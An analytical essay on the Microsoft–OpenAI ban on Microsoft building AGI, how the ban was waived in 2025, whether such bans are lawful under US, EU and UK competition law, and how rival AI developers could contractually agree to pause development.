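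MAI-1 is hard to reconcile with the claim, relayed by TelecomLive, that the agreement barred Microsoft from building frontier models and limited it to building smaller ones and adapting OpenAI's. The cap may have been fixed, allowing a model close to the frontier in early 2024 but then holding Microsoft at that level while its rivals trained larger ones. OpenAI may also have decided that MAI-1 was no threat and chosen not to object.

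The ban evidently did not stop Microsoft from preparing for its end. On 6 November 2025, nine days after the ban ended, Suleyman announced the MAI Superintelligence Team. Its chief scientist, Karén Simonyan, had come from Inflection in the same deal as Suleyman, and Microsoft had already hired other members from Google, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic. Suleyman told Goldman and Kahn that Microsoft's "self-sufficiency effort" had been under way for about a year, so most of it took place under the ban.

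He expected Microsoft to take several years to be fully on that path. Yet by June 2026, *Microsoft Reduces OpenAI Dependency With In-House Frontier Models* (Sweezy, 2026) described Microsoft's new models as direct competition for OpenAI. Seven months is very little time to hire researchers, obtain chips and train a frontier model, but Microsoft didn't have to start from nothing. A holder who wants a ban to leave the other company well behind would have to limit hiring and chip purchases too. Few companies would agree to that, because they need the same people and chips for ordinary products.

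Microsoft nearly took over OpenAI's staff in November 2023. Within hours of OpenAI's board firing Altman, Microsoft set up a subsidiary, Microsoft RAI Inc., and offered to hire him and his colleagues. It put the cost of absorbing the team at roughly $25 billion, according to GeekWire. If the ban already applied, it presumably covered Microsoft's subsidiaries. But only OpenAI was entitled to enforce it, and after the hires OpenAI would have lacked most of its researchers and perhaps the will to sue its largest investor.

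### Why OpenAI let Microsoft go

OpenAI lifted the ban because it needed Microsoft's consent to replace the structure that capped its investors' profits, a change it had announced in December 2024. According to an internal OpenAI memo from June 2019, which GeekWire found among the court filings, Microsoft had approval rights over "Major Decisions", including changes to the company's structure. Such decisions needed the approval of investors who had together contributed more than half the money, and Microsoft had contributed 85 per cent. Michael Wetter, a Microsoft executive, testified that Microsoft's approval rights covered the restructuring.

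OpenAI was also short of time, because a funding round led by the Japanese investor SoftBank depended on completing the restructuring by the end of 2025. Microsoft could wait. The Decoder reported in June that the company was threatening to stall, which would preserve its existing rights to revenue. There were also rumours that OpenAI might take legal action against Microsoft for anti-competitive behaviour. That complaint would have been awkward, because Microsoft's promise not to build a rival AGI itself limited competition with OpenAI.

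Microsoft seems to have cared more about the access clause than about the ban in these talks. Arab News' *Microsoft and OpenAI dueling over artificial general intelligence, The Information reports* (2025) reports that Microsoft asked OpenAI to remove the clause and OpenAI refused. Microsoft also wanted rights to OpenAI's technology beyond 2030. Press accounts from that month do not list freedom to build AGI among Microsoft's demands, but the October agreement included it.

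Outsiders can't tell what OpenAI got in return for lifting the ban, because the companies settled it together with all their other terms. Microsoft ended up with a stake of about 27 per cent, worth roughly $135 billion, and OpenAI agreed to buy another $250 billion of Azure services. In exchange, Microsoft approved the restructuring and gave up its right of first refusal, the right to be offered OpenAI's computing business before any other supplier. *As OpenAI restructures, Microsoft locks in long-term gains* (Nolan, 2025) quotes the technology analyst Zeus Kerravala as saying that Microsoft had traded cloud exclusivity, which it was struggling to deliver anyway, for "technological certainty and long-term IP access".

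Microsoft could have argued in court that the ban unlawfully restricted competition. But a lawsuit might have taken years and would have damaged its relationship with OpenAI, which supplied the models in Microsoft's own products. Using its veto was quicker and cheaper. A lawsuit wouldn't have helped OpenAI either, because even if it had caught Microsoft in a clear breach and won, it would still have needed Microsoft's signature by the end of the year.

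### The terms of October 2025 and April 2026

| Subject | Before October 2025 | October 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's own AGI work | Reportedly banned until 2030 | Allowed, alone or with others | No change announced |
| Compute limit | Reported cap on Microsoft's models | Only for models that use OpenAI's technology, before AGI is declared | Not mentioned |
| Microsoft's access to models after AGI | Ends | Continues through 2032 | Continues through 2032 |
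| Microsoft's licence | Exclusive | Exclusive until AGI | Non-exclusive |
| OpenAI's payments to Microsoft | 20 per cent of revenue | Until a panel verifies AGI | Through 2030, up to a total cap |

The October terms removed Microsoft's worst danger, because a declaration of AGI could no longer cut it off from OpenAI's later models. AGI still affected exclusivity, the revenue share and Microsoft's access to OpenAI's confidential research methods. Nolan notes that Microsoft could apply what it learned from those methods to its own AGI models. The compute thresholds were the remaining check on that, but they apply only if Microsoft "uses" OpenAI's intellectual property, which is again hard to prove. If a Microsoft engineer studied OpenAI's training methods in 2024 and designed a new model in 2026, the companies could argue for a long time about whether the thresholds covered it.

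OpenAI's plan to sell its products through Amazon's cloud then reopened the deal, because Microsoft feared it would breach the Azure contract. The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft rewrite their deal* reports that Altman and Nadella negotiated the changes personally. Under the amended terms, which Microsoft published on 27 April 2026, OpenAI can sell through any cloud provider and Microsoft no longer pays OpenAI a share of revenue. OpenAI continues to pay Microsoft a revenue share through 2030, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". GeekWire, citing The Information, reports that these payments are capped at $38 billion.

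Willison reads the phrase about technology progress as ending the AGI clause, and The Decoder also reports that the clause is gone. The phrase itself covers only the payments. But the licence is now non-exclusive and has a fixed end date, so a declaration of AGI would change little.

It is unclear whether the compute thresholds still apply, and only the amended contract would settle the question. They were in force in February 2026, when Microsoft and OpenAI jointly confirmed that the October terms stood. The April announcement does not mention them, and terms that an amendment does not change normally stay in force, which suggests that the thresholds continue. But they were to apply until OpenAI declared AGI, and OpenAI's president has since said that AGI is no longer a contractual trigger. If the companies deleted the declaration process and kept the thresholds, the thresholds no longer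 have an end date of their own and might last until the licence ends in 2032. The companies may equally have dropped both.

The answer may not matter much to Microsoft's current work. Suleyman told Business Insider, as Briefly quotes him, that Microsoft has to train frontier models "with our own data and compute". Models built without OpenAI's technology fall outside the thresholds, whatever happened in April. For a model that did use it, the limit could be tighter than it first looked. OpenAI described the thresholds as far above the systems behind the leading models of October 2025, but if the thresholds are fixed, that margin shrinks as developers train larger models.

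*Microsoft Gives Up Exclusive Rights to OpenAI Models Amid Partnership Reset* (Malik, 2026), published in July 2026, almost certainly describes the April deal and not a third renegotiation. It says the companies "have revised their partnership again", but every term it lists matches the April announcement: the non-exclusive licence through 2032, OpenAI's freedom to use other clouds, the end of Microsoft's revenue share and the capped payments through 2030. It does not discuss the thresholds or Microsoft's freedom to pursue AGI.

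### The waiver problem

OpenAI could release Microsoft because Microsoft had made the promise to OpenAI alone. Any restraint that one company owes to another has the same weakness, because the two can agree to end it for a price. Suppose freedom to build AGI is worth 30 to the restrained company, and the ban is worth 10 to the other. The restrained company will pay up to 30 to be free, and the other will accept anything above 10. At a price of 18, the restrained company gains 12 and the other gains 8, so both agree to end the ban.

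Suppose lifting the ban also exposes the public to a harm of 50. The two companies together gain 20 and the public loses 50, so the world is worse off by 30. The price is still 18, and would be even if the harm were 5,000, because neither company bears the harm.

The holder can also waive the ban in exchange for something other than money. Suppose it wants the restrained company's consent to a restructuring, which is worth 25 to the holder and would cost the restrained company 5 to give. If they trade the consent for the waiver, the holder gains 15 (25 minus the 10 that the ban was worth) and the restrained company gains 25. Microsoft and OpenAI made roughly this trade in October 2025, although the real figures are unknown and they exchanged much else.

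Such a ban is also most likely to disappear when it begins to matter. In 2019, when few people in the industry took AGI seriously, the freedom to build it might have been worth only 4 to Microsoft, while the ban was worth 10 to OpenAI. No price for lifting the ban would have suited both companies, so it was stable. As AGI came to look achievable, that freedom became more valuable to Microsoft, and the ban may have become more valuable to OpenAI too. But once the freedom is worth more to Microsoft than the ban is to OpenAI, a deal to lift the ban is possible.

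The harm of 50 is an assumption, and people disagree about whether it is a harm at all. Someone who thinks another competitor would make AI cheaper, or stop one company from controlling it, would count Microsoft's release from its promise as a public benefit. The companies leave that benefit out of their calculation too.

A charity that counted the public harm as its own loss would not agree to the waiver, because it would want at least 60 (10 plus 50) and the restrained company would never offer more than 30. OpenAI was supposed to be something like that charity, since a nonprofit controlled it and its stated mission was to benefit humanity. But in 2025 it also urgently needed money, and the funding depended on Microsoft.

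A drafter can instead require an independent body's consent to any waiver. That body needs its own enforceable right under the contract, because otherwise the two companies can normally agree to change any term, including the consent requirement. Requiring any waiver fee to go to a third party would help less, since the companies could hide the payment in a cloud contract or a share sale.

A notice period is easier to negotiate. If a waiver took effect a year after the companies announced it, regulators and the public would have time to object before development began. Microsoft's release had no notice period, and the companies announced it on the day they completed the restructuring.

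## Checking that a ban on competing in AGI is lawful

No judge ever ruled on Microsoft's promise to stay out of AGI, so it remains uncertain whether OpenAI could have enforced it. Such a promise can be void even if both companies signed it willingly and with good legal advice, because it affects people who never agreed to it. These include customers who lose a possible supplier and other AI companies that lose a possible partner. Competition law protects them partly by making some promises unenforceable, and the restricted company can raise this defence as soon as the other company sues.

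The holder can also lose money. Under US federal law, people injured by an unlawful restraint can generally claim three times their losses. Cooley's *Europe’s New Tech-Licensing Rules* (2026), a law firm's note, warns of "severe quasi-criminal fines and civil damages" in the EU. Choosing a lenient governing law doesn't help much, because the competition rules that apply are those of the market the agreement affects. Two American companies that sell AI in Europe have to satisfy European competition law even if their contract chooses Delaware law.

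### Employees and companies under California law

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all have their headquarters in California. Section 16600 of the state's Business and Professions Code voids any contract that keeps a person or company out of a lawful occupation or line of business, but only "to that extent", so the rest of the contract can survive. If a court had struck down the ban on Microsoft on this ground, OpenAI could still have kept the investment.

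The California Supreme Court applies the section strictly to employees. In *Edwards v. Arthur Andersen* (2008), an accounting firm had made a tax manager promise not to serve certain clients for limited periods after he left. The court rejected the firm's argument that so narrow a limit was harmless and held the promise void, because the legislature had made no exception for narrow or reasonable limits on employees. An AI company in California therefore can't stop its researchers from leaving to build AGI elsewhere, although it can protect its trade secrets.

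The same rule does not apply between companies. In *Ixchel Pharma, LLC v. Biogen, Inc*, Justice Liu (2020) wrote for a unanimous court that promises between businesses are subject to the rule of reason, so a judge has to ask whether they harm competition more than they help it. If the stricter rule did apply, almost any AGI ban under California law would be void, whatever the reason for it.

### How Ixchel resembles an AGI ban

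Ixchel was a small biotechnology company with an idea for treating Friedreich's ataxia, a rare disease of the nervous system. It could not afford to develop the drug alone, so in 2016 it made an agreement with Forward Pharma. Forward would run and pay for clinical trials, and Ixchel would receive royalties. Forward could end the agreement at any time with 60 days' notice.

Forward was also in a patent dispute with Biogen, which sold a multiple sclerosis drug with the same active ingredient, dimethyl fumarate. Biogen paid Forward $1.25 billion for a patent licence and a settlement. Section 2.13 of that settlement required Forward to end its work with Ixchel and barred it from working with any other partner to develop a drug with that ingredient for any human disease. Forward gave Ixchel its 60 days' notice, and Ixchel never found another partner.

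| | Ixchel's case | Microsoft and OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Restrained company | Forward | Microsoft |
| Holder | Biogen, which sold a drug with the same ingredient | OpenAI |
| Forbidden work | Developing drugs with that ingredient for or with others | Developing AGI |
| Who received the technology licence | The holder | The restrained company |
| How much of the business the ban covered | All or most of it, Ixchel alleged | One part of a very large company |
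| Outsider who lost a partner | Ixchel | Any company that wanted to build AGI with Microsoft |

Whether the restricted company granted or received the licence matters most. Biogen received rights from Forward and shared no research that Forward could have exploited, so section 2.13 seems to have protected only Biogen's sales. OpenAI gave Microsoft access to its technology, so it could argue that it needed protection from a partner that had seen how its models worked. But section 2.13 covered a single ingredient, while AGI would by definition be useful in most kinds of work, so a ban on developing it could remove a competitor from many more markets.

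Liu drew the rule of reason from more than a century of cases. The court had struck down business agreements meant to create a monopoly, limit supply or fix prices, including an 1892 pact among dynamite makers to limit output. It had upheld others that restricted trade only as a side effect, such as a 1937 deal in which a merchant bought whiskey from one distillery in return for being its only merchant in California. A 1920 case fits this pattern poorly, because the court relied on the literal words of the statute to void a promise by the seller of a harbour dredge to stay out of the dredging business. A company trying to escape an AGI ban would surely cite that case, though it carries little weight after *Ixchel*.

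The judges did not say whether section 2.13 was valid, so *Ixchel* gives a test for an AGI ban but no example of a ban that passed it.

The case also shows how hard it is for an outsider to challenge such a clause. A federal district court had dismissed Ixchel's antitrust claims because Ixchel was not a suitable party to bring them. Ixchel then argued that Biogen had wrongfully interfered with its contract with Forward. Because Forward could end that contract at any time, the California Supreme Court required Ixchel to show that Biogen had done something independently unlawful, such as imposing an unreasonable restraint. A start-up that lost its partner to an AGI ban would face the same burden.

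### The rule of reason in federal court

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main federal antitrust statute, prohibits contracts in restraint of trade. Courts apply it only to unreasonable restraints, because read literally it would cover nearly every contract. According to Business Law Today's *Recent Developments in Antitrust Litigation 2025*, parties usually dispute whether an agreement exists, whether the court should condemn it automatically ("per se") or apply the rule of reason, and, under the rule of reason, whether the restraint is reasonable.

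Under the rule of reason, the challenger must first prove substantial harm to competition in a particular market. If it does, the companies must show a benefit to competition, such as a product that neither could have made alone. The challenger can then try to show that a less restrictive agreement would have achieved the same benefit. If it can't, some courts weigh the harm against the benefit.

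An AGI ban is hard to challenge at the start of this process because nobody sells AGI yet, so there are no prices to compare. A challenger would do better to define the market as today's frontier models and show that the ban kept a strong rival out of it. The defence is weakest on whether a narrower ban would have been enough. OpenAI would have to explain why it didn't just prohibit Microsoft from using OpenAI's technology to build AGI and leave Microsoft free to try other methods.

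Public safety is not much of a defence either, because the rule of reason weighs effects on competition. A judge applying it would not normally count a lower risk of catastrophe as a benefit of the ban.

Courts usually don't condemn a restraint automatically if it is "ancillary", meaning that it supports a legitimate joint project and is reasonably necessary to it. The idea goes back to Judge William Howard Taft's opinion in *United States v. Addyston Pipe & Steel* (1898). In a modern example, *Polk Bros. v. Forest City* (1985), two retailers planned to share a building. One sold appliances and the other building supplies, and each promised not to sell the other's goods. The appeals court refused to condemn the promises automatically, because neither retailer would have wanted to bring in customers for a neighbour that undercut it.

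Including a licence in a deal isn't enough to make a ban on competing lawful. In *Palmer v. BRG of Georgia* (1990), a national company that ran bar exam courses licensed its materials to a local competitor for a share of the revenue. The national company agreed not to compete in Georgia, and the local company agreed not to compete in the rest of the country. The price of the course in Georgia rose from $150 to more than $400. The Supreme Court held the arrangement unlawful on its face because the two companies had divided the market.

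OpenAI and Microsoft's early terms can look like either case. On a favorable reading, Microsoft supplied money and computing, OpenAI supplied research, and the ban protected their project from a partner with inside knowledge. A lawyer challenging the terms would describe a division of the market, in which Microsoft left AGI to OpenAI and OpenAI had to buy its computing from Microsoft. The favorable reading seems stronger for 2019, when the companies did different things and shared a real project, but it weakened as they began selling competing products.

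The National Cooperative Research and Production Act also requires courts to judge research joint ventures under the rule of reason, and it limits damages for ventures that notify the government. The Act doesn't protect restrictions on a member's other research, unless they are reasonably required to stop misuse of confidential information or of the venture's results. A total AGI ban would be hard to justify on those grounds.

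### What American regulators and courts have examined

In January 2025, staff of the Federal Trade Commission reported on three AI partnerships: Microsoft's with OpenAI, and Amazon's and Google's with Anthropic. They found that the cloud companies had received shares in revenue, rights to be consulted and some exclusive rights, and that the developers had to spend much of the investment on their partner's cloud services. The staff did not conclude that anyone had broken the law, but they worried that such terms could make it harder for other companies to obtain computing and engineers, make it expensive for developers to change suppliers, and give the cloud companies sensitive information that their rivals lacked.

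Most of these concerns are about the cloud company's power, whereas an AGI ban restricts that company. But the one about sensitive information helps both sides of the argument over a ban. It supports OpenAI's case that it needed protection from Microsoft, and it also shows how much two potential rivals already knew about each other.

In October 2025, ChatGPT subscribers filed a proposed class action against Microsoft over its partnership with OpenAI. Their complaint, *Bryant et al v. Microsoft Corporation* (2025), calls the two companies horizontal competitors and alleges that a secret agreement let Microsoft control OpenAI's supply of computing. The subscribers claimed that this raised ChatGPT's prices per token to 100 to 200 times those of its competitors during a price war in February 2025. Microsoft called the claims "devoid of fact and economic sense" and asked the court to dismiss them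 or send them to arbitration, according to Law360's case page, *Bryant et al v. Microsoft Corporation*.

In September 2026 Judge P. Casey Pitts refused to order arbitration but dismissed the antitrust claim, according to Law360's *ChatGPT Users' Antitrust Suit Against Microsoft Gets Trimmed*. Microsoft had argued at the April hearing that the subscribers' injury was indirect and speculative, according to Miller's *Microsoft wants ChatGPT subscribers' US claims sent to arbitration or dismissed* (2026). A dismissal on that ground would decide who can sue, not whether the agreement was lawful, so the ruling should not be read as approval of the partnership. The suit was also about OpenAI's computing supply, so it is only an indirect guide to a ban on AGI research.

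Elon Musk may yet obtain a more useful ruling. In July he won an order that could lead the court to consider his antitrust claims against OpenAI and Microsoft (Swift and Wilts, 2026, *Musk turns to antitrust claims over OpenAI-Microsoft alliance after charity loss*).

### The European exemptions

Article 101(1) of the EU's main treaty on economic matters prohibits agreements that restrict competition. Article 101(3) exempts agreements that improve production or technical progress, give consumers a fair share of the benefit, contain no unnecessary restrictions and leave enough competition. The European Commission publishes "block exemptions", which treat whole categories of agreement as meeting these conditions, so that companies don't have to prove it each time. Two could cover an AGI partnership, one for technology licences and one for joint research.

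The European Commission's *Commission Regulation (EU) 2026/877* (2026) replaced the 2014 version of the licensing exemption on 1 May 2026 and runs until 30 April 2038. It applies to competitors if their combined market share is no more than 20 per cent, and to other companies if each has no more than 30 per cent. Two companies with 12 and 9 per cent of the market would therefore be over the limit if they compete with each other, but under it if they don't. Companies that start under the limit and outgrow it keep the exemption for three more calendar years.

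An AGI ban can lose the exemption even below those limits. If the companies compete, the regulation classes any restriction on a party's own research and development as "hardcore", which removes the exemption from the whole agreement. If they don't compete, only the research restriction loses the exemption. Both rules have an exception for restrictions that are indispensable to keep the licensed know-how from reaching third parties.

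That exception is narrow. In its 2014 guidelines, since replaced, the Commission gave the example of a licensee that trains certain employees to use the secret know-how, and said it may be enough to keep those employees out of research with other companies. On the same reasoning, OpenAI could have kept Microsoft engineers who had seen its methods out of research with other companies, but it could hardly have stopped Microsoft's other researchers from working on AGI.

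It therefore matters whether the parties compete, and companies count as competitors if they are already in the market or could realistically enter it soon. According to the law firm Van Bael & Bellis (2026), the new EU definition is broader than the old one because it no longer depends on how a company would respond to a price increase. If companies become competitors only after signing, the regulation continues to treat them as non-competitors until they materially amend the agreement. Companies that renegotiate their partnership about every two years, as Microsoft and OpenAI did, would keep losing that treatment.

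The research exemption, Regulation 2023/1066, is more promising. It covers joint research and research that one company pays another to do, and competitors can qualify with a combined market share of up to 25 per cent. While the research continues, the parties may agree not to do competing research in the same field. But a ban counts as a hardcore restriction if it covers unrelated fields or continues after the research ends.

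The original OpenAI deal might have failed another condition, which is that all parties must generally have full access to the final results. Microsoft was to lose access to new technology once OpenAI's board declared AGI, so the most important result of the research could have gone to OpenAI alone.

An agreement outside both exemptions isn't automatically illegal. The companies can still argue that it meets Article 101(3), or that the ban was objectively necessary to a lawful project. But they have to show this on the facts, which is difficult when the ban covers independent research.

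### Restraint of trade in England

The UK has its own competition statute and block exemptions, which resemble the EU's. Its new licensing rules also took effect on 1 May 2026, and parties to agreements that complied with the old rules have until 30 April 2027 to adapt them, TechRound reports.

Under a much older doctrine, English judges also treat a contract in restraint of trade as void unless it protects a legitimate interest, goes no further than is reasonable between the parties and does not harm the public interest. The party seeking to enforce the clause must show that it is reasonable between the parties. Judges give weight to what experienced companies of similar bargaining power have agreed, and assess the clause as of the day the parties signed it.

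In the leading case, Thorsten Nordenfelt, a manufacturer of guns and ammunition, sold his business and promised to stay out of that trade anywhere in the world for 25 years. The House of Lords upheld the promise in 1894 because the customers were governments across the world, so a local ban would not have protected the buyer. Nordenfelt had also promised not to compete with the buyer in any other way, but the Court of Appeal had already struck out that promise as too broad.

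A worldwide AGI ban could likewise be reasonable, since companies sell AI worldwide. The ban's length is harder to defend. In *Esso v Harper's Garage* (1968), the House of Lords upheld an agreement that tied a petrol station to one supplier for about four and a half years and refused to enforce a similar one for 21 years. Four years is short in the petrol trade but covers several generations of AI models. Nordenfelt had also sold his business, so the buyer needed protection for what it had bought. That justification doesn't apply to a cloud company that merely invests in an AI developer, because it hasn't sold a business.

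English courts can delete excessive words from a clause and enforce what remains, as the Supreme Court did with an employee's promise in *Tillman v Egon Zehnder* (2019), but they will not rewrite the clause. A drafter should therefore put the AGI ban, the hiring limit and the limit on working with others in separate sentences, so that a court can delete one and still enforce the others.

### Protecting joint research or suppressing a rival

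A ban on competing can encourage investment. Liu observes that limits on outside dealing can keep a company's partners from exploiting its research. Suppose company A spends 100 on research. If A alone can use the results, it earns 150 and profits by 50. If its partner B copies the results and competes, A earns 70 and loses 30. Expecting that loss, A would refuse to share the research or not do it at all, and the public would lose a product.

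But a narrower promise may solve the same problem. Suppose B promises only not to use A's results, and A can prevent half of all copying. A's average earnings are then 110, which still covers its costs. In this example, A needs a wider ban only if it can prevent less than 37.5 per cent of copying. The best argument for a total AGI ban is therefore that copying is hard to detect, because an outsider can't easily see which ideas went into a model. The best reply is that separate teams, access logs and an auditor can make copying easier to detect without forbidding the research.

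The objection to bans is that they remove the rivals most likely to succeed. Few companies have the money, chips and staff to build frontier models, so losing even one can matter. Krishnamurthy writes in *Musk-OpenAI Trial Previews How Antitrust Will Steer AI’s Future* that economists have long thought "divided technical leadership" can produce beneficial innovation. A second developer might also find a safer or cheaper method that the first overlooked. A limit on copying preserves that benefit, which a total ban eliminates.

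### One clause in four versions

Suppose A and B both build frontier models and sell them in all three places, and B promises A not to develop AGI. Assume the contract defines AGI clearly. The outcomes below are estimates because no court has ruled on such a clause.

| What B promises | United States | European Union | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|---|
| To stay out of AGI for ten years in return for cash | Almost certainly unlawful | Almost certainly unlawful | Almost certainly void |
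| To do no AGI work of its own during four years of joint AGI research with A | Could survive if B sees A's secrets | Could survive if B shares in the results and market shares are low | Could survive |
| The same, and for five years after the research ends | Probably fails | Probably fails | Probably fails |
| Not to use A's confidential technology to develop AGI while it remains secret | Likely to survive | Likely to survive | Likely to survive |

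The cash version fails because A pays a rival to stay away and the public gets nothing in return. Shortening the ban from ten years to two would hardly help in an American court, which can strike down a bare agreement between rivals not to compete, however short it is.

The length of a ban matters much more when there is a real joint project. A four-year ban that ends with the research has an obvious purpose. In the five years afterwards, A still has a reason to protect its secrets, but the promise not to use them already protects them. If A thinks the secrets will remain valuable for only 18 months, it should ask for 18 months and record its reasons when it signs.

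Narrowing the scope of a clause that is too strong can make it lawful. A might let B do AGI research but cap B's training compute during the project, or bar only the staff who have seen A's methods from that research. Barring those staff is easier to defend than the cap, because a cap also restricts models that B builds without using anything from A.

The limit on using A's technology is legally the safest in all three systems because it does not restrict B's independent research. It is also the weakest protection against AGI, since B can still build it without A's technology. Microsoft has had roughly this freedom since October 2025.

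## Agreements among rival developers to slow down or stop

In a joint pause, each company makes a promise to the others and receives the same promise from them. No two of them could privately trade away the restriction, as Microsoft and OpenAI did, but all of them together could. The pause would also have a public purpose, which is to give safety research time to catch up. Even so, American competition law would probably treat it more harshly than Microsoft's promise, because the companies are direct rivals with no shared project to protect.

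### Why a developer may refuse to stop alone

In June 2026 Anthropic said it expected to slow down or pause if it could verify that other developers at or near the frontier had done so, but it did not offer to go first. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* explains that one company could pause immediately, though this would mostly change who led. If a slowdown let the least cautious developers catch up, everyone could be less safe. On that reasoning, even a company that cared only about safety might keep developing AI.

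Commercial incentives point the same way. Suppose companies A and B each choose whether to stop, and the figures show each company's earnings in billions of dollars, minus the costs of racing and any accidents.

| | B stops | B continues |
|---|---|---|
| **A stops** | A earns 6, B earns 6 | A earns 0, B earns 10 |
| **A continues** | A earns 10, B earns 0 | A earns 2, B earns 2 |

If developer B stops, developer A earns 6 by stopping too and 10 by continuing. If B continues, A earns nothing by stopping and 2 by continuing. A does better by continuing whatever B does, and the same is true of B, so both continue and earn 2, although each would earn 6 if both stopped. Economists call this a prisoner's dilemma, and Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) applied the term to the AI companies in July.

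The numbers are invented, and different ones would change the problem. If A thought racing ahead alone was dangerous enough to lower the value of doing so from 10 to 5, it would prefer to stop as long as B stopped. A would then need only reassurance that B would stop, not a threat of punishment. Anthropic's June post describes a preference of this kind, but Anthropic cannot be sure that its rivals share it. In 2023 an open letter asked every developer to pause large training runs for six months. Tens of thousands of people signed it, but no company paused (Felstead, 2026, *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*).

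Companies sometimes stop briefly on their own. Axios reports that, according to Altman, the Hugging Face incident forced OpenAI to pause its model training. A company gives up far less by stopping briefly after an accident than by stopping indefinitely while rivals carry on.

### How large a penalty would have to be

Now suppose A and B sign an agreement to stop, with a penalty for breach. If B keeps its promise, A gains 4 by breaking its own (10 minus 6). A will comply only if the penalty it can expect is larger than that:

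chance of detection × penalty > 4

With an 80 per cent chance of detection, the penalty must exceed $5 billion to deter A from cheating. It must exceed $8 billion if the chance is 50 per cent, and $40 billion if it is 10 per cent. These penalties are also large enough if A expects B to cheat, because A then gains only $2 billion by cheating as well.

In practice, the gain from breaking a pause could be much larger. Buntz (2026) reports in *Anthropic floats a pause on AI development* that investors had just valued Anthropic at $965 billion. If a company worth that much could raise its value by 4 per cent by breaking a pause, it would gain about $39 billion. With a 10 per cent chance of detection, the penalty would have to exceed $386 billion to deter a breach. No company would agree to that, and courts often refuse to enforce an agreed payment that is out of proportion to the harm.

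Fast detection can reduce the penalty an agreement needs, or remove the need for one. Suppose B resumes development as soon as it catches A breaking the agreement, early enough that A has gained nothing from its head start. A then earns $2 billion if B catches it and $10 billion if not. If *p* is the chance of detection, A earns an average of 10 − 8*p* billion dollars, which is less than the $6 billion it would earn by complying when *p* is above 50 per cent. The agreement then needs no penalty. At 10 per cent, it would still need one of more than $32 billion.

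A drafter should settle inspection rights before arguing about penalties, because violations could be hard to detect. Anthropic concedes that training runs are far easier to hide than missile silos, and that whoever continued development in secret could take the lead. Full compliance also becomes less likely as more companies sign. If six companies each have a 90 per cent chance of complying, and their decisions are independent, the chance that all six comply is 53 per cent.

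### Designs for a joint pause

A company can make a promise to stop that takes effect only when every rival on a named list has made the same promise. Until B signs, A continues and earns 2 instead of nothing, so A loses nothing by signing first. But this doesn't prevent either company from cheating after both have signed.

It is hard to decide which companies must sign. If all six must, the last one can demand concessions or block the pause. If four are enough, the other two can get ahead. Neither rule would cover a company founded next year. One solution is to let the pause lapse when any outsider trains a model above a stated amount of compute. Chinese developers are the obvious outsiders. Berkowitz quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as saying that the lead of American companies over authoritarian countries limits how far democracies can slow down. If that lead were six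 months, American companies would lose it during a nine-month pause.

In a post that Willison (2026) reproduces, the AI researcher Jeremy Howard proposed a version that needs a promise from only one company. The company with the top-ranked model would agree not to use it for frontier research, while everyone else would get access to it. He argued that the frontier would then, by definition, not advance. That seems too strong, because a rival could use the model to build a better one. The rival would then have to stop in its turn, so the frontier would still advance, but more slowly. The parties would also need to agree on a ranking. Howard opposes slowing down, and meant the proposal as a challenge to companies that say they want to.

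A pause can instead depend on a test result. Felstead describes a scheme by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett in which developers test their models for dangerous capabilities. When a model fails, its developer stops work on it and notifies the others, which pause work on similar models. They resume once the developer has investigated the danger and the models meet agreed safety thresholds. This stops less work than a general pause and sets conditions for ending it. But it gives every company a reason to choose easy tests, since one company's failure stops them all, and companies could dispute which models are "similar". A careful contract would have an outsider choose the tests and would define similarity by something measurable, such as training compute or the score on a named test.

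Rosenbacke and colleagues go further and would give an outside supervisor the power to stop work. A team inside each company would have the employee-level access that Anthropic and OpenAI have already promised to evaluators. Its pay would come from a pooled fund run by an independent body, so no company could stop paying a critic. A concern would go to a named senior person in the company, then to the board and then to the independent body, with a time limit at each step. The supervisor could halt three kinds of action:

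- starting a training run above a stated amount of compute
- releasing a model above a stated level of capability
- letting AI agents operate outside a sealed test environment.

The contract would also have to limit the supervisor by setting out what evidence a stop requires, how long a stop lasts and how a company can appeal quickly. In an emergency the supervisor could order a short stop, which only the independent body could extend. Stops would take effect only after a set number of companies had signed the contract, because a stop that bound a single company would put it at a disadvantage.

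Rosenbacke and colleagues model their proposal for supervising AI companies on the New York clearing house, which examined its member banks before the United States had a central bank and could suspend or expel any that failed the examination. Expulsion presumably hurt because banks needed the clearing house to settle payments with each other. AI companies do not depend on each other in that way, so Rosenbacke and colleagues suggest that investors, insurers, cloud providers and customers make supervision a condition of doing business.

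They admit that a contract is weakest when it is most needed, because a company required to stop years of work could withdraw, restructure or move the work to another country. They write that the contract "will not hold the unwilling" and conclude that lasting oversight needs legislation. A contract can slow withdrawal, for example by requiring a year's notice during which existing stops still apply, and it can cover affiliates and successors, but these terms do not bind a company that never signs.

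### What companies said and signed in 2026

Anthropic said in its June post that the world should have the option to slow or pause AI development. It said a credible pause would need several companies in several countries, a trigger, a condition for lifting it and someone to adjudicate. Anthropic promised research and meetings on how to achieve this, but did not promise to pause. Buntz notes that the company had also just filed confidentially for a share offering, which would give it more money to build models.

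In July, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). The signatories included Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic. *Pacing the Frontier* said that each company was under intense pressure not to slow down unilaterally, and asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for a deliberate slowdown. It did not ask the companies to stop. One signatory, John Schulman of Thinking Machines, added that he wanted companies to start designing such mechanisms before the government got involved.

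The chief executives' statements of 12 September drew more attention but were no more binding. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) proposed three steps. Companies would admit outside evaluators, then developers in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and finally governments would seek a global agreement. Anthropic committed only to admitting the evaluators. Amodei also wrote that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress", so the essay was not a promise to stop.

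According to Berkowitz, Elon Musk wrote "Dario is right" an hour after the essay appeared. At 12.30 p.m. Sam Altman wrote that he agreed "we need to pace the frontier". At 7 p.m. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind called the direction correct but said that "the details need working through". Altman did accept the evaluators, but none of the three named a limit, a date or a trigger, so a court would have had nothing to enforce even if they had meant to make a contract.

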